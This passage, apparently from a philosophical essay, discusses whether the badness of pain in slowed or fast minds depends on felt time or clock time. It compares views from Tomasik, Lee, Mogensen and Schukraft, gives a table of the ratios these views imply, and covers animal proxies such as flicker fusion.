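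Someone else asked what would follow if the bursts took no time. Their total clock time would be zero however many there were, so on the clock-time view the pain wouldn't count, even though it would still hurt. Counting the bursts would avoid this result. Mogensen said the objection was interesting and he would have to think more about it. Clock time is the wrong measure if experience consists of instants, but nobody has shown that it does.

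### Giving clock time some weight

In *Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?*, Tomasik thinks the speed of a brain's processing affects the value of its experiences, but allows that physical time might also matter. He suggests we might feel that a mind running ten times as fast is only eight times as important. One possible reason is that basic physical events, such as the movements of electrons, are no slower in a computer with a low clock speed. If we regard these events as small parts of the computation, a slower run of the same computation contains more of them.

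This is a reason to give weight to clock time for an ordinary computer, but not for a uniformly slowed brain. The brain's electrons have slowed too, so the copy's year of toothache contains exactly as many basic events as the woman's minute.

### Whether felt duration can be measured at all

The philosopher Geoffrey Lee denies that a stretch of experience has a felt length of its own. *Subjective Duration* (Lee 2013) begins with a choice between two equally intense pains, each lasting an hour. During one, the sufferer's brain runs twice as fast. Lee expects most people to choose the other on the grounds that it would feel half as long, but he thinks this choice rests on a mistake.

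Lee thinks experience is a series of brief units, each presenting a short stretch of time all at once. He imagines two subjects, Quickly and Slowly, who both have five minutes of equally intense pain, although time passes faster for Quickly. They feel the same pain at every moment, and Lee holds that a long pain is nothing more than its moments, so their pains don't differ in themselves. By the same reasoning, a five-minute pain and a fifteen-minute pain in one person don't differ in themselves either.

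The pains can still differ in how long they seem afterwards, but Lee acknowledges that this doesn't appear to be what makes a pain bad. Few people would be reassured to hear that a terrible pain would seem short once it was over. He concludes that there may be no straightforward way to measure amounts of pain, which would be a problem for almost every theory of welfare. This conclusion is hard to accept, because most people could not be as sure of any theory about the units of experience as they are that fifteen minutes of pain is worse than five.

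Mogensen has a narrower worry that if felt duration depends on how much thinking goes on, there may be no common unit for comparing it across very different minds, just as there is none for comparing the charge that flows through a wire with the water that flows through a pipe. This is less of a problem for a uniformly slowed copy of a mind, because each event in the copy corresponds to one in the original. It is more of a problem for a forest or a nation, which has no faster original to compare it with.

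### How far the verdicts diverge

Tomasik's factor of eight covers only one speed, but we can extend it to others in at least two ways. We could use a weighted sum of felt time and clock time, with weights of 7/9 and 2/9 so that the total is eight at ten times normal speed. Or we could apply the factor of eight to every tenfold change in speed. Each tenfold slowing would then make the same experience 25 per cent worse, because it would last ten times as long and each second would count an eighth as much.

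The table applies these views to the copy's toothache and to a mind slowed a millionfold, for which a year of pain feels like about 32 seconds.

| What counts | A year of pain that feels like a minute, compared with an ordinary minute | A year of pain at a millionth of normal speed, compared with an ordinary hour |
|---|---|---|
| Felt time only | equally bad | the hour is 114 times as bad |
| Clock time only | 525,600 times as bad | the year is 8,760 times as bad |
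| Fixed shares of both | about 117,000 times as bad | the year is about 1,950 times as bad |
| A factor of eight for each tenfold change | 3.6 times as bad | the hour is about 30 times as bad |
| Lee's view | no clear ratio | no clear ratio |

For the mind slowed a millionfold, judging by felt time and judging by clock time give results that differ by a factor of a million, and they give different answers about which pain to relieve first. The two versions of Tomasik's figure also give different answers about which to relieve first, so saying that both kinds of time matter doesn't settle the question.

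Weighting the views by how likely they seem doesn't settle the question either, because the result depends on the unit chosen. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that only felt time counts and gives clock time the other 1 per cent. If she counts the woman's toothache as one unit of badness on either view, the copy's averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 525,600, or about 5,257 units. If she instead counts the copy's toothache as one unit, the woman's averages about 0.99, so the two are almost equally bad. She needs a reason to choose one unit over the other, and it isn't obvious what that could be.

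Duration might matter for desires as well as for pain. Bostrom (2006), in *Desire, time and ethical weight*, argued that desires have more ethical weight the longer they last, measured in subjective time. One of Mogensen's commenters thought that a wish to marry, or for less suffering in the world, doesn't become more important because the person experiences time twice as fast. If so, a slow mind's wishes about the world could count as much as anyone's, even if a year of its pain counted for very little.

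### Measuring felt time in real animals

With real animals, we have to measure how much slower one mind is than another, whereas in a thought experiment we can stipulate it. Schukraft put the chance that species differ in felt time in a morally relevant way at about 70 per cent. He identified 13 possible measures, based on features such as reaction times and how finely the senses divide time. From these he estimated that species differ by no more than a factor of 100, with humans near the middle. He thought songbirds and honeybees might have two to ten times as many moments of experience per second as people.

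Mogensen puts the chance at 10 to 30 per cent, mainly because he doubts that such differences matter rather than that they exist. He would therefore give less weight than Schukraft to small, fast animals such as the pied flycatcher, and more to slow ones such as the leatherback turtle.

Schukraft accepted that we can measure felt time only through proxies. Flicker fusion is one of the easiest to measure, but it may reflect only the eye or the visual system. Tomasik points out that swordfish warm the tissue around their eyes, which lets them detect faster flicker without necessarily speeding up the rest of the brain. Lee adds that human hearing has much finer time resolution than vision, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly for sounds than for sights.

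Tomasik suggests that the energy a brain uses may be a better guide to moral weight, since faster and more complex processing both use more energy. But this measure could badly undervalue slow minds of the kind Dyson imagined. His creature at 3 K uses a hundredth as much energy per moment as a human, so each of its moments would seem to matter only a hundredth as much, even though Dyson assumed its life would feel the same.

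Flicker fusion would correctly measure how much a uniformly slowed human's experience had slowed, because everything in her would have slowed equally. At a millionth of normal speed, a light would look steady to her if it flashed more often than about once every four and a half hours, and this threshold rate would be exactly a millionth of the normal one. In a turtle, vision, reactions and nerve signals may each differ from ours by a different factor, and we would need a theory of felt duration to know which factor to use.
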